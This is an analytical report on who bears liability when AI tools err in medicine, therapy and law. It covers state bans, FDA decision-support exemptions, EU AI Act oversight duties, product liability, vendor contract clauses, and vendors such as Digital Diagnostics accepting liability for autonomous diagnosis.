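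The bans may also push people towards worse products. Nevada's ban applies to systems "specifically programmed" to provide mental health care, and Illinois exempts self-help materials that don't purport to offer therapy. General-purpose chatbots could plausibly fall outside both laws, even though people confide in them. After Illinois passed its law, the mental health app Ash stopped serving people there and complained that general chatbots remained available.

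The third criticism is that supervision may be nominal. Laws that require "review and approval" depend on therapists noticing bad plans, but the medical experiments give little reason to expect that they will, and nobody has run comparable experiments on therapists. A therapist with a full caseload who approves AI-drafted plans at the end of the day could satisfy the Illinois Act while catching few errors. The client could name a licensed person in a complaint, which has some value, but might not get better care.

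### Enforcement and federal pre-emption

No fine under the Illinois, Nevada or Utah law is publicly known. The laws can still have an effect without fines, since Ash left Illinois without being fined. But a rule against selling AI therapy is much easier to enforce than a rule about careful review. A regulator can find an advertisement online, but to show that a therapist approved a plan without reading it, the regulator needs computer records or a complaint from someone who noticed.

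Federal law may weaken some of these rules. It already prevents states from applying most insurance laws to health plans that employers fund themselves, which cover most Americans insured through work. State laws on claim denials therefore don't protect many people who might expect them to.

The House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on enforcing many state AI laws in May 2025, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. In December 2025, President Donald Trump ordered the Justice Department to create a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. An executive order can't repeal a state law by itself, and states kept legislating. In late September 2026, while Newsom was deciding which bills to sign, leading AI executives met Trump and endorsed a federal approach that favours self-regulation, according to WilmerHale's *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation*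 (2026).

Pre-emption could make professionals more exposed to liability. States have traditionally controlled professional licensing, so a federal law that stops them from regulating AI companies might leave a therapist's duties intact. Illinois could then lose its power to fine a company for selling AI therapy but still hold a therapist fully responsible for everything an AI note-taker writes.

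## How does a human reviewer change what regulators ask of the vendor?

In the United States, some medical software is exempt from federal device regulation because a clinician reviews its output before it affects a patient. The European Union instead requires vendors of high-risk AI to design systems that people can oversee, and requires the organisations using those systems to assign competent people to oversee them. Both approaches depend on human review, but neither specifies how many errors reviewers must catch.

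### The four conditions for exemption

The 21st Century Cures Act set four conditions in 2016. According to the current guidance, FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), software that meets all of them is not a medical device:

1. It does not analyse medical images, signals from diagnostic tests, or patterns such as a heart trace.
2. It displays or analyses medical information, such as symptoms, test results or clinical guidelines.
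3. It supports a health professional, or gives them recommendations, in preventing, diagnosing or treating a disease.
4. Its purpose is to let that professional independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that the developer does not intend them to rely primarily on the software.

The last two conditions require a professional, so a program that gave the same recommendation directly to a patient would be a device. However, the FDA chooses not to enforce its rules against some low-risk software for patients.

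Exempt vendors don't have to meet the FDA's requirements before or after a product goes on sale, as Haynes Boone's *A New Era for Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains. For a typical device, these can include giving the FDA evidence of safety and effectiveness, running a quality system, and reporting serious injuries the product may have caused. Without such reports, the FDA may never notice that doctors in twenty hospitals approved the same wrong recommendation, because each case can look like one doctor's mistake.

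### What the FDA changed in January 2026

Under the FDA's September 2022 guidance, a program met the third condition only if it offered a list of options. A program that named a single diagnosis or treatment, or gave a risk score for a specific disease, was a device. According to the law firm Frier Levitt, critics said this forced developers to add artificial choices to tools even where clinical guidelines pointed to one best answer. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) reports that some critics, including the chairman of the Senate's health committee, argued that the FDA had added conditions that weren't in the statute.

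The FDA issued revised guidance on 6 January 2026 and made a minor correction on 29 January. In *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*, Gonzalez and Newberger (2026) quote Marty Makary, then the FDA's commissioner, as saying the revision would "cut unnecessary regulation and promote innovation". They consider it unusual that the agency made such large changes without first asking for public comment.

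A program may now give a single recommendation if only one option is clinically appropriate and the program meets the other conditions. The FDA still thinks such a program fails the third condition, but it doesn't intend to enforce the device rules against it. The agency could therefore reverse this change without a new law from Congress.

The FDA still regulates software for urgent decisions as a device. It reasons that a clinician who has to act quickly is unlikely to have time to review the basis for a recommendation, and that automation bias increases when people are rushed. One of its examples is software that detects sepsis from a patient's record and raises an alert. The developers of Duke's Sepsis Watch took care to make it qualify as decision support, but a new program like it would probably be a device today.

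The guidance pairs many of its examples with a similar program on the other side of the line:

| FDA does not intend to enforce device rules | FDA regulates as a device |
|---|---|
| Drafts a report, with a diagnosis, from a radiologist's written findings | Does the same but also analyses the image |
| Predicts the risk of future heart and circulation problems | Predicts that risk for the next 24 hours |
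| Recommends a care pathway for chronic low back pain | Recommends one for acute back pain after an injury |

In the first pair, the vendor avoids the device rules only if a radiologist has already done the looking.

### Crossing the line without changing the model

One of the FDA's examples is a program that gives a doctor a list of follow-up options after a woman's annual mammogram. It uses her medical record, including the radiologist's report. Its developer trained it on 100,000 cases from ten clinical sites.

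The program meets the first condition because it uses the written report, not the mammogram. It meets the second because a report and a medical record are ordinary medical information, and the third because it gives a doctor a list of options. The decision isn't urgent, and the developer expects the doctor to have enough time and training to assess the supporting studies.

It is still a device, because it fails the fourth condition in three ways. The developer doesn't adequately disclose which information the program takes from the record. The developer also doesn't describe the training and test data in enough detail, such as the breakdown by breast density or ethnicity, for the doctor to judge whether the results apply to her patients. And the doctor can't see which factors most influenced the recommendation.

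If the vendor supplied all three, the program would presumably be exempt, even if the model were unchanged and made the same errors. The doctor could better judge whether the program suits her patients in general. But she couldn't tell from the mix of breast densities in the training data that today's list leaves out the biopsy this patient needs.

Disclosure can also make the doctor easier to blame. The FDA recommends that vendors describe their data and test results so that doctors can spot weaknesses such as the insulin program's lower accuracy for the patient's ethnic group. With that description, a doctor could have given the program's recommendation less weight, and the patient might have avoided harm. But if the doctor had followed the program anyway, the patient's lawyer would have a document showing that the vendor had disclosed the problem.

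### Why "support" is cheaper than "diagnosis"

A vendor whose program might need FDA review has good reason to present it as decision support. If the program offers options, explains the basis for them and leaves the decision to the doctor, the vendor can avoid the cost of review and reach customers sooner. Katten's *FDA Clinical Decision Support Software Guidance Refresh*, a law firm's note for readers including investors and product leaders, describes the favoured design as one that "offers options rather than commands".

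Suzanne Levy Friedman, a lawyer at Honigman, told MedTech Dive that most generative AI tools in medicine are "dancing around the FDA-regulated space". "No one really wants to be the guinea pig," she said. Companies concentrate on administrative tools, or on tools that follow established guidelines, until the FDA explains what it will require of other kinds of tool.

A vendor can't change how the FDA treats a diagnostic program just by relabeling it, because the FDA also considers what the software does and how the company advertises it. JD Supra's *(Don't Fear) the Regulator* warns that claims about clinical decision-making or urgent use can bring even lower-risk software under FDA oversight. HeartWise's brochure promised more than the company later claimed in court, and that kind of mismatch could cause trouble.

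Within those limits, the statement that the doctor makes the decision helps keep the product outside device regulation and later supports the vendor's argument in court that the product only advised a professional. The exemption doesn't protect the vendor from a lawsuit, but a patient who sues over exempt software has no FDA review of it to consult, and the doctor's approval is on record.

The weak point is the assumption that doctors can catch the AI's errors. The FDA acknowledges automation bias and excludes urgent tasks partly for that reason. For other tasks, it accepts a developer's expectation that doctors will have enough time, but the developer can't guarantee this because the hospital sets the schedule. Doctors in the main experiments missed more than half of the AI's errors, including in tasks that weren't urgent.

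### The case for the exemption

Congress had a sensible reason to exempt some software. According to the Federation of American Hospitals' comments to the FDA (FAH 2020), lawmakers wanted to avoid over-regulating fast-changing technologies that could improve care. A program that warns a doctor about a dangerous combination of drugs does roughly what a reference book does, only faster. If every update needed FDA review, the wait could leave patients worse off.

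The exemption also respects clinical judgment. Doctors routinely weigh advice from colleagues, journals and guidelines that no regulator has approved, and they know things about the patient that aren't in a program's data. The 2026 change makes sense on this view, since adding a second-best treatment to a list just to satisfy the FDA doesn't improve anyone's decision.

This defence is strongest for programs that apply a published guideline. In one of the FDA's examples, a program lists treatment options for kidney failure and shows how the patient's details match the guideline's criteria, so a doctor can check each match. The defence is much weaker for a program that finds statistical patterns nobody has described before, because the doctor can read how the developer built the model but can't check the recommendation. Selbst's point about undetectable errors applies here. The exemption still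 treats both kinds of program alike, as long as the disclosures are good enough.

### The FDA's 2026 consultation

Generative AI is harder to fit into these rules because one program can give a huge range of answers. On 18 August 2026 the FDA published a discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, and invited comments until 19 October. The agency says the paper is not draft guidance and proposes no policy change.

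*FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026), by Innolitics, a consultancy that helps companies get devices cleared, describes a grid with two axes. One measures how independently the software acts, in four steps: giving information, directing someone to act, acting under a clinician's supervision, and acting alone. The other measures how bad the consequences of a wrong output would be. Advice to put hydrocortisone on a poison ivy rash ranks low, while advice on whether to go to hospital with chest pain ranks high. The FDA would expect more evidence for products that sit higher on the grid.

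A human reviewer would still reduce what the FDA asks of the vendor, because supervised action ranks below autonomous action. But the discussion paper rejects the simplest way of adding a reviewer, which is to tell users to "talk to your doctor", because that would not make an output any less directive. Patient-facing software might also rank as riskier, because patients are less able to check the output.

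The paper suggests testing a product somewhat as medical schools test doctors, with standard exams followed by checks in realistic settings. The tests would cover whether the product leads doctors to trust it too much (automation bias) and whether a program that takes actions waits for human approval before doing anything irreversible. A vendor could then have to answer for encouraging too much trust, which would shift some responsibility for missed errors away from the reviewer.

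The FDA also asked whether it should accept more uncertainty before a product goes on sale in return for closer monitoring afterwards. One option is for independent clinicians to review a sample of real outputs to measure the program's error rate, rather than to approve each patient's result. Innolitics supports the trade-off, arguing that studies before launch cover only one version of a model and can bankrupt a company before it earns anything. However, the first patients, and the doctors who sign off on their care, may bear more of the consequences of errors that an earlier study might have found.

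RAPS's *GenAI* reports more than 500 comments. *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* (Vaidya, 2026) reports that groups representing health care providers want technology companies to be responsible for the safety and performance of these devices, because the makers are best equipped to evaluate them. Kellie Owens, a medical ethicist at New York University, takes a similar view in MedTech Dive. She thinks vendors should make sure their products keep working well, but says "that's not always happening". She also says hospitals should vet the tools and use them responsibly.

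Business groups want the FDA to give more weight to the human reviewer. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) argues that the risk rating should reflect "the presence and qualifications of any human reviewer", and that the FDA should apply the Cures Act exemptions before placing a product on its risk grid. The Chamber is right that a qualified reviewer can reduce risk, but presence and qualifications reveal little about whether the reviewer has time to check the output. Its better argument is that sharp boundaries between categories could lead manufacturers to "design around category boundaries rather than around actual risk", an incentive the Cures Act already creates.

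Hospitals have not consistently asked for more regulation of vendors. In an earlier FDA consultation in 2025, the American Hospital Association urged the agency to apply any new evaluation standards only to AI-enabled medical devices, according to 24x7. The new standards would then not cover exempt software, whose vendors have the fewest duties. RAPS's *Industry groups urge FDA to use existing controls to monitor AI-assisted devices* reports that device makers said in the same consultation that existing controls were sufficient.

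It isn't clear whether the FDA has authorised a generative AI device yet. A government spokesperson told MedTech Dive that it had not, although it has authorised more than 1,500 devices with some AI in them. Innolitics says that in December 2025 the FDA cleared a product from UpDoc with a narrow language-model function under clinician supervision. They may disagree about what counts as generative AI, since Innolitics describes UpDoc's product as a conversational layer around a fixed protocol.

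### Oversight as a duty in the European Union

EU law gives the vendor no comparable exemption. Software that provides information for a doctor's diagnosis or treatment decision is generally a medical device and usually needs an assessment by an independent certification body. AI in such a device is high-risk under the AI Act of 2024. The Act also lists high-risk uses outside medical devices, such as sorting emergency patients by urgency and helping judges research the law, but the list does not include software that helps lawyers draft documents.

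Article 14 sets the duties of the "provider", which is usually the vendor. The provider must design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The people assigned to oversee it must be able to:

- understand its abilities and limits well enough to notice when something is wrong;
- stay aware of automation bias;
- interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use the system, or override its output;
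- interrupt it safely.

The provider must build in the necessary measures where technically feasible, identify measures for the deployer to take, or both. For the chest scan program, this might mean marking the area behind each finding, warning the radiologist about poor-quality images and making it as easy to reject a draft as to approve it. The Act doesn't prescribe these particular features.

Article 26 covers the deployer, in this case the hospital, which must assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". The hospital must also follow the provider's instructions and monitor the system. If it has reason to think the system presents a serious risk, it must stop using the system and tell the provider. Regulators can fine a provider or deployer that breaks these duties up to €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover,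 whichever is higher, with lower limits for small companies.

The EU approach divides responsibility better than the American exemption does, because it gives duties to both the company that designs the screen and the hospital that sets the workload. Making review possible can exempt a vendor from regulation in the US, but in the EU it is one of the requirements a vendor must meet before selling the product.

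But Article 26 doesn't mention time, so a lot depends on how regulators read its general wording. A regulator could reasonably decide that a radiologist with two minutes per scan lacks "the necessary support", but a hospital could reply that support means training and technical help. Awareness of automation bias may not help much either, judging by the Pakistani trial in which planted errors misled doctors trained to evaluate AI output.

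The Act also creates a milder version of the American incentive. A system whose use is on the Act's high-risk list can avoid the high-risk label if, for example, it only prepares for a human assessment or improves work a person has already finished. This exception doesn't apply to systems that profile individuals or to AI that is high-risk because it is part of a medical device.

None of these duties applies yet to high-risk systems. They were due to apply to the listed uses in August 2026, but amendments adopted that year postponed them to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Systems already on the market by then will generally have to comply only if their design changes significantly, so an older scan reader could stay in use without meeting Article 14. In December 2025 the European Commission also proposed moving medical devices to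 a part of the Act where Article 14 would no longer apply to them directly.

### What the AI Act leaves to the courts

A patient harmed by a wrong report can complain to a regulator under the Act but can't use the Act to claim compensation. Claims against the manufacturer fall under EU product liability law, and negligence claims against the radiologist or hospital fall under each country's own law.

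National courts will therefore have to decide what a breach of the Act proves. Suppose a hospital assigned oversight to a junior doctor with no training on the program. A court might treat this as strong evidence of negligence, or it might still require the patient to show that a trained doctor would have found the tumour. German law, for instance, allows claims for breach of a statute meant to protect the injured person, but German courts would have to decide whether Articles 14 and 26 qualify.

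The Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive in 2022 that would have made this easier. It would have let courts presume, in some cases, that a defendant's breach of duty had caused the AI's harmful output or its failure to produce an output. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement.

The Act also doesn't specify how much the person doing the oversight should have to pay. It gives an employed radiologist no duties, but a self-employed doctor can be the deployer and would then have to meet Article 26 personally. If an employed radiologist is sued, records showing that the hospital provided no training would support the defence. If the hospital did provide training and gave the radiologist clear authority to override the program, the patient's lawyer can ask why the radiologist didn't override it.

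## Can the loss be passed back to the vendor?

A hospital or professional who has paid for an AI error can sometimes recover part of the money from the vendor, but in the United States this is difficult. A patient's product liability claim may fail because courts disagree about whether software is a product. A contribution claim requires proof that the vendor was at fault. A contract claim depends on what the vendor promised, which is usually very little. The law is slowly becoming less favourable to vendors, particularly in the European Union, where new product liability rules apply from 9 December 2026.

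### Is the software a product?

Suppose the patient with the missed tumour sues both the radiologist and the vendor. The radiologist has good reason to hope the claim against the vendor succeeds, because whatever the vendor pays may reduce what the radiologist's insurer owes. But a court may dismiss that claim at the start if it decides that the program isn't a product.

American courts tend to treat software as a service rather than a product, which *Humans Outside the Loop* (Tschider, 2024) attributes to the law's focus on tangible goods. A program that controls a physical machine has a fair chance of counting as part of a product, but one that only gives a doctor a recommendation is less likely to. A court may not consider a program a product even if the FDA classifies it as a medical device. Charlotte Tschider, a law professor at Loyola University Chicago, thinks the distinction between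 products and services is out of date because it comes from a time when a service was an arrangement between two parties and only products were mass-produced.

Some courts have moved away from the view that software is not a product. In *Corley v. Stryker*, which Tschider cites, the court treated the software used to create an implant as a necessary part of the product. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida let product liability claims proceed against Character.AI, whose chatbots a 14-year-old boy had used before he killed himself. The judge treated the app as a product for claims about defects in the app itself, but not for claims about ideas or expressions within it. The parties later agreed to settle, so the claims never went to a jury.

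That distinction could be hard to apply in the scan case. The vendor might argue that a wrong sentence in a draft report is an expression, while the patient would argue that the sentence was wrong because the vendor trained the model badly.

### What was the defect?

Even if the program is a product, a wrong output doesn't prove it was defective. A program that misses one tumour in fifty may be as good as anyone could have made it. To prove a design defect, the patient usually has to show that a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the risk at a reasonable cost. The alternative might be a scan program trained on more scans of small tumours. To show that this would have helped, the patient's experts would need the vendor's training data and test results, which they can't get until the lawsuit is well under way.

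To prove a manufacturing defect, the patient must show that the product departed from its intended design. Training an AI model is both design and manufacture, as Tschider points out, so it is hard to say what would count as a departure. If the hospital has adapted the program to its own data, the vendor can also argue that the adaptation introduced the fault.

She suggests that courts should let patients rely on circumstantial evidence early in a case, such as when the harm ordinarily happens only because of a defect. This would help if a surgical robot suddenly swung sideways, but much less with a missed tumour, since careful radiologists miss tumours too.

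A vendor accused of failing to warn about the program's weaknesses may invoke the learned-intermediary doctrine as a defense. Under this doctrine, the maker of a medical product can usually meet its duty to warn by warning the doctor instead of the patient.

Lawyers have the additional problem that US product liability law mainly covers injury to people and damage to property. A client who loses a case because a program missed a precedent has normally lost only money, so the lawyer's chance of recovering anything from the vendor depends mostly on the contract.

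### How the licence helped HeartWise

*Sampson v. HeartWise*, the Alabama lawsuit over a heart-screening program and a patient's death, shows how a contract can help a vendor defend itself against someone who never signed it. HeartWise's licence provided that the clinic "retains final decision-making authority with respect to patient care". According to the opinion published by Justia, HeartWise compared its program to an X-ray, which a doctor orders and interprets.

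Joshua Sampson's widow argued that HeartWise knew clinics would rely on its reports, so a mistake in one could foreseeably injure a patient. She cited a case about a child electrocuted by a vending machine in a motel. The court in that case had let a jury consider the supplier's liability, even though the child's family had no contract with the supplier.

The Alabama Supreme Court agreed that a serious mistake in a report could foreseeably injure a patient. But it read the licence as making HeartWise responsible for only two kinds of mistake: entering the test data wrongly and building inaccurate protocols into the software. The widow had alleged neither and had no evidence of either. She had accused HeartWise of misinterpreting the ultrasound and failing to refer her husband to a cardiologist, but the court considered both tasks the doctors' responsibility.

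Her own expert witness, a cardiologist, testified that the program suited people in their fifties and that the clinic should never have put a 29-year-old through it. "This is not a fault of HeartWise," he said. The court also observed that her allegations concerned medical care, which falls under a state malpractice law that she agreed did not apply to HeartWise.

So the court did not hold that a developer avoids liability whenever a doctor makes the final decision. A family that could prove the software's range for a "normal" heart was wrong would have a much better case. The licence couldn't waive the widow's rights, but it narrowed what HeartWise could be at fault for.

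The fraud claim survived because there was evidence that the family had looked at HeartWise's website before booking. One justice dissented on this point, noting that Sampson's intake form listed "Sister" as how he heard about the clinic. A vendor's advertising may therefore be easier to challenge in court than its software, but that is little help to a doctor whose patient never saw the advertising.

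If a jury found the clinic's doctors negligent, the doctors would have trouble recovering anything from HeartWise, even with proof that its software was at fault. Unlike most states, Alabama generally does not allow one negligent defendant to claim contribution from another.

### Why contribution claims are rarely worth bringing

Most states allow contribution, but it works best when a jury has already divided the fault, and most malpractice claims settle before trial. Suppose the radiologist's insurer settles for $400,000 and thinks the vendor was 30 per cent responsible. The insurer would have to prove the vendor's share in a separate claim worth at most $120,000, and expert witnesses on radiology and machine learning could cost more than that.

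In many states, an insurer that settles with the patient can pursue the vendor only if the settlement also ended the patient's claim against the vendor. The insurer must therefore pay to resolve that claim first. A vendor that settles with the patient in good faith is usually protected from contribution claims, even if it paid much less than its share.

The radiologist's defence can also weaken a later claim against the vendor. A radiologist who has argued that the tumour was almost invisible will struggle to argue later that a properly designed program would have found it. The vendor will say that the tumour was either obvious, in which case the radiologist should have seen it, or so faint that no reasonable program would have found it.

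Even a successful claim is worth only what the vendor can pay, and a young software company may have few assets. According to Bettelheim, the AMA wants laws requiring AI companies to carry adequate liability insurance.

### What vendors promise, and what they don't

A hospital with a good contract could avoid most of these difficulties, but standard terms tend to leave responsibility with the customer. OpenAI's *Business terms* make the customer "solely responsible for all use of the Outputs" and for evaluating their accuracy, "including by utilizing human review as appropriate". An OpenAI services agreement contains nearly the same clause but doesn't mention human review.

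OpenAI does accept some liability for outputs. Under its *Service terms* (2026), updated in November 2026, it will indemnify API customers, who build its models into their own software, against claims that an output infringes intellectual property. The indemnity has exceptions and would not help a hospital sued over a missed tumour, but it shows that a vendor can accept liability for its model's outputs when it wants to reassure customers.

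Legal software may come with two sets of terms, because the vendor often builds it on another company's model. Thomson Reuters, which sells legal research tools, has posted on its website a copy of the earlier Anthropic policy, which required professional review. A law firm that advises consumers could therefore owe a duty of review that originated with a company it has never dealt with.

The duty can also change after the customer signs. Anthropic's *Usage policy update* limited the company's requirements for high-risk uses to outputs that reach consumers and excluded dealings between businesses. Anthropic tells customers that it will keep updating the policy as its technology and the risks evolve.

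Erin Silvertooth, a psychiatrist in Texas, quotes disclaimers that she considers typical for clinical tools in *Clinical AI liability lands on you, not the vendor* (2026), without naming the products. One is "User assumes full responsibility for all clinical decisions." She concludes that a clinician who uses such a tool is responsible for its mistakes.

That is too strong, because a patient who never accepted the disclaimer can still sue the vendor. But she is right that the disclaimer doesn't protect the doctor. When she reviewed cases for the Texas Medical Board, the panels considered what the doctor knew and documented, and what a prudent doctor would have done. Nobody asked about the software's terms. She advises doctors to treat each disclaimer as an instruction, so that "Output may contain errors" becomes a reminder to look for them.

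Software contracts also commonly cap the vendor's liability, often at the fees the customer paid over the previous year, and some require the customer to indemnify the vendor. Suppose a court orders the hospital to pay the patient $1 million, the vendor's share of the fault is 30 per cent, and the hospital pays $100,000 a year for the program. If the clauses cover contribution claims and a court enforces them, the loss ends up as follows:

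| Contract term | Hospital's loss | Vendor's loss |
|---|---|---|
| No term on liability | $700,000 | $300,000 |
| Cap at one year's fees | $900,000 | $100,000 |
| Hospital indemnifies vendor for claims arising from its use of the program | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Vendor indemnifies hospital in full for software errors | $0 | $1,000,000 |

If the hospital has indemnified the vendor, it could win $300,000 in contribution and then have to pay it back.

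An independent radiologist who never signed the hospital's contract might not be bound by its cap, and so might be in a better position than the hospital. But users of many tools must also accept terms themselves. Silvertooth describes clicking "I agree" on a software update for a tool she uses in her practice, as she had often done without reading the terms.

### How a review clause works as a defence

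A clause requiring professional review can help the vendor whether or not the review took place. If the radiologist approved the draft without reading the scan, the vendor can argue that the hospital broke the contract and that this caused the injury. If the radiologist read the scan and also missed the tumour, the vendor can argue that a qualified person saw the same images and reached the same conclusion. The vendor can make either argument without explaining why the program failed.

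Tschider calls people in this position "liability shields". In her sample contract, a factory agrees to hold a robotics company harmless if the factory doesn't follow the company's manual. If the manual requires a worker to supervise the robot and intervene, the company can blame almost any accident on poor supervision. So the important duty may be in a manual that nobody negotiated.

Her main example is Tesla, whose manual tells drivers to be prepared to take corrective action at all times. Before the *Benavides* verdict, she observed that Tesla had defeated most lawsuits by arguing that the driver should have corrected the car. The jury still found Tesla partly at fault in that case, where the victims had never agreed to Tesla's terms. Patients are in a similar position, so a vendor's review clause may protect it less against them than against the hospital that accepted the clause.

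Courts rarely refuse to enforce clearly drafted limits on liability. Tschider thinks they should refuse when a clause transfers AI liability to an individual, because the reviewer can't see how the system works and the vendor then has less reason to make it safe. She would not apply this to clauses that transfer liability to a sophisticated organisation, so her argument would protect a self-employed therapist but probably not a hospital.

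Review clauses are defensible when a company sells a general-purpose model. The company doesn't know whether a customer will use it to write poems or prescriptions, and the customer can better judge how much checking each use needs. Without such clauses, the company might charge more or refuse medical customers altogether. The clauses are much harder to defend when a vendor built its program to read chest scans and sold it by promising to save radiologists time. That vendor knows radiologists may save time by cutting back on the review its contract requires.

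### California's ban on blaming the AI

Since 1 January 2026, California's AB 316 has barred defendants who "developed, modified, or used" AI from arguing that it "autonomously caused the harm" (FindLaw, *California Code, Civil Code*). Baker Botts, a law firm, calls the ban "narrow but targeted" and writes that some developers had tried this defence. According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 316 (Krell)*, the state's federation of labour unions supported the bill, while the state's chamber of commerce and TechNet, a technology industry group, opposed it.

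AB 316 doesn't shift liability from professionals to vendors. It applies to anyone who used the AI, so a radiologist can't blame an autonomous program either. Defendants may still present evidence about causation, foreseeability and the fault of other people. When a human has signed off, the vendor's natural defence is that the human should have caught the error, and AB 316 still allows that defence. AB 2575, which Governor Newsom vetoed in September 2026, would have restricted it.

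The law may also not cover simpler software. The definition of AI in Public.Law's *Civil Code section 1714.46* requires a system to "infer from the input it receives how to generate outputs". A program that only compares measurements with fixed ranges, as HeartWise's apparently did, might not meet that definition.

### The new European rules

The European Union's *Directive 2024/2853* (2024) goes much further for patients. It treats software, including AI, as a product. It covers products marketed after 8 December 2026, a date recently corrected from 9 December, according to Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026). Older products stay under the previous rules, but Jones Day's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) notes that a substantial modification or update may bring them under the new ones.

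If the scan program went on sale in Europe next year, a patient whose tumour it missed would have several advantages over an American patient:

- Once the patient has enough evidence to make the claim plausible, the court can order the vendor to disclose relevant evidence. If the vendor doesn't comply, the court presumes that the program was defective.
- If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the patient may only have to show that a defect, or its link to the injury, is likely. The court then presumes it, and the vendor has to rebut the presumption.
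- The court also presumes a defect if the program breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of harm. The AI Act's requirement that people be able to oversee a system might become such a rule once it applies.
- The vendor owes the patient no less because the radiologist missed the tumour too.
- The vendor can't use a contract to limit what it owes the patient.

A European patient could therefore recover the full loss from the vendor, even if the radiologist had also been careless. This removes much of the pressure to sue the radiologist just because they are the easier target.

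The directive doesn't necessarily settle who bears the loss in the end. It leaves contribution between the vendor and the radiologist to national law, and its ban on contractual limits protects only the injured person, so a vendor that had paid the patient might still use an indemnity clause to recover the money from the hospital. The loss could also pass to the vendor, because the directive lets anyone who has legally taken over the patient's rights bring the claim. If national law or a contract gives those rights to an insurer that has paid the patient, the insurer could sue the vendor using the same presumptions.

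A hospital can also become the manufacturer. The directive's definition includes an organisation that develops a product for its own use. An organisation that substantially modifies someone else's product and puts it into service can be liable as its manufacturer. A hospital that retrained the scan program extensively on its own images might therefore have no vendor to pass the loss to.

The directive covers death, personal injury and some damage to property and data. Personal injury includes medically recognised psychological harm, so a therapy client might have a claim against the maker of a harmful program. A lawyer's client who lost a case would have no such claim, because the loss is purely financial. In many countries, a vendor can escape liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time. Reed Smith reports that Germany is keeping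 this defence and that Finland will continue to exclude it.

All 27 member states must put the directive into national law by 9 December 2026. By Reed Smith's count, only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished by late summer, and five countries, including Spain and Portugal, had made no publicly known progress. People generally can't enforce a directive directly against a private company, so patients in countries that miss the deadline may have to rely on the old law until their parliaments act.

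## What happens when vendors accept liability for AI that works without review?

Most vendors' contracts leave the customer responsible for a wrong output, but a few companies have accepted liability for AI that makes a narrow medical decision by itself. Digital Diagnostics has done so publicly for a program that screens for an eye disease. Doctronic carries malpractice insurance for a system that renews prescriptions in Utah, although its doctors were still reviewing every renewal in August 2026. No publicly known claim has tested either arrangement.

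### Screening for eye disease without a specialist

Diabetic retinopathy is damage to the blood vessels at the back of the eye that can cause blindness if not treated in time. In April 2018 the FDA authorised the program IDx-DR, now LumineticsCore, to detect it in primary care clinics. Robeznieks describes the program in *Why health care AI can't replace medicine's human component* as the first AI the agency cleared to make this diagnosis on the spot without a specialist's review.

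A member of the clinic's staff photographs the patient's eyes. If the program detects more than mild retinopathy, it recommends seeing an eye specialist; otherwise, it recommends another test in a year. It doesn't choose a treatment or look for other eye diseases, such as glaucoma. The clinic has to decide whether the test suits the patient, take usable photographs, and make sure patients with positive results see a specialist.

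The main trial enrolled 900 people with diabetes and no known retinopathy at ten primary care sites. Michael Abràmoff, the eye doctor who founded the company, published the results with colleagues in 2018. Clinic staff took the photographs after a few hours' training, and an independent reading centre graded more detailed images of the same eyes. Of the 819 people with complete results, 198 had more than mild retinopathy. The program detected it in 173 of them and correctly cleared 556 of the other 621 people. After adjusting for how they recruited patients, the researchers reported a sensitivity of 87.2 per cent and a specificity of 90.7 per cent.

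The program cleared 581 people, and 25 of them (about 4 per cent) had the disease. Few family doctors can read retinal photographs well enough to find those 25. If the law required family doctors to sign each result, the signature would do little except allow patients to sue them.

### What the company has promised

Abràmoff told an AMA audience that doctors are liable for their diagnoses, and that a company claiming its AI does what a specialist does must also "assume liability". Robeznieks reports that Abràmoff's company is aligned with the AMA's policy on autonomous AI.

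The AMA adopted that policy in 2019. According to Nashville Medical News, it holds that liability should fall on whoever is best placed to know an AI system's risks and prevent harm. When a problem arises directly from an autonomous system's failure or misdiagnosis, that is the developer, who "must accept this liability". The policy would also assign all applicable liability to anyone who requires the use of AI, such as a hospital that made its doctors use the insulin program. It commits the AMA to lobby for these rules but doesn't bind courts or companies.

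Digital Diagnostics' promise covers only the program's own errors. In *Lessons Learned About Autonomous AI* (2020), Abràmoff and two co-authors limited the developer's liability to harm from the diagnosis when a clinic uses the device properly and for its approved purpose. The promise probably wouldn't cover a clinic that tested someone the label excludes, such as a patient with blurred vision. It probably also wouldn't cover a clinic that never told a patient about a positive result, because the program's result would have been correct.

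Liability would be harder to assign in some cases. If the program missed the disease in a poor photograph, the company could blame the clinic's photography, and the clinic could reply that the program should have rejected the image. The company's contracts with clinics don't appear to be public, so it is unclear how they would settle such a dispute or whether they cap what the company would pay.

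Accepting liability also helps vendors sell their products, because a family doctor has little reason to buy a test that could lead to a lawsuit over a disease they can't diagnose themselves. Digital Diagnostics' *Autonomous AI systems in the face of liability, regulations, and costs* (2023), which announces a paper Abràmoff wrote with researchers at Stanford and Harvard, lists malpractice among the largest concerns about autonomous AI.

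### Why a narrow task is easier to insure

An insurer can put a price on this promise because the program does one thing and researchers have measured how often it gets that wrong. Suppose clinics test 10,000 patients a year, 2,000 of them have the disease, and the program misses 13 per cent of those, or 260. Most of the 260 will suffer no lasting harm, because the disease usually progresses slowly and another test is due in a year. If one missed patient in 1,000 eventually wins $500,000, the insurer can expect an average of 0.26 successful claims from each year's tests, at a cost of $130,000, or $13 per test. The claim rate and the award are invented, but an insurer could replace them with real figures as claims came in.

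This calculation is much harder for a general-purpose model. A hospital might use the same model to summarise records and suggest drug doses. These tasks have different error rates, and errors in them have different consequences, but the developer may not know which customers use the model for which task. An update can also change the error rates, so the developer would have to measure them again.

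A company can still build a narrow product with generative AI and accept liability for that product alone. Doctronic's prescription service is the closest example.

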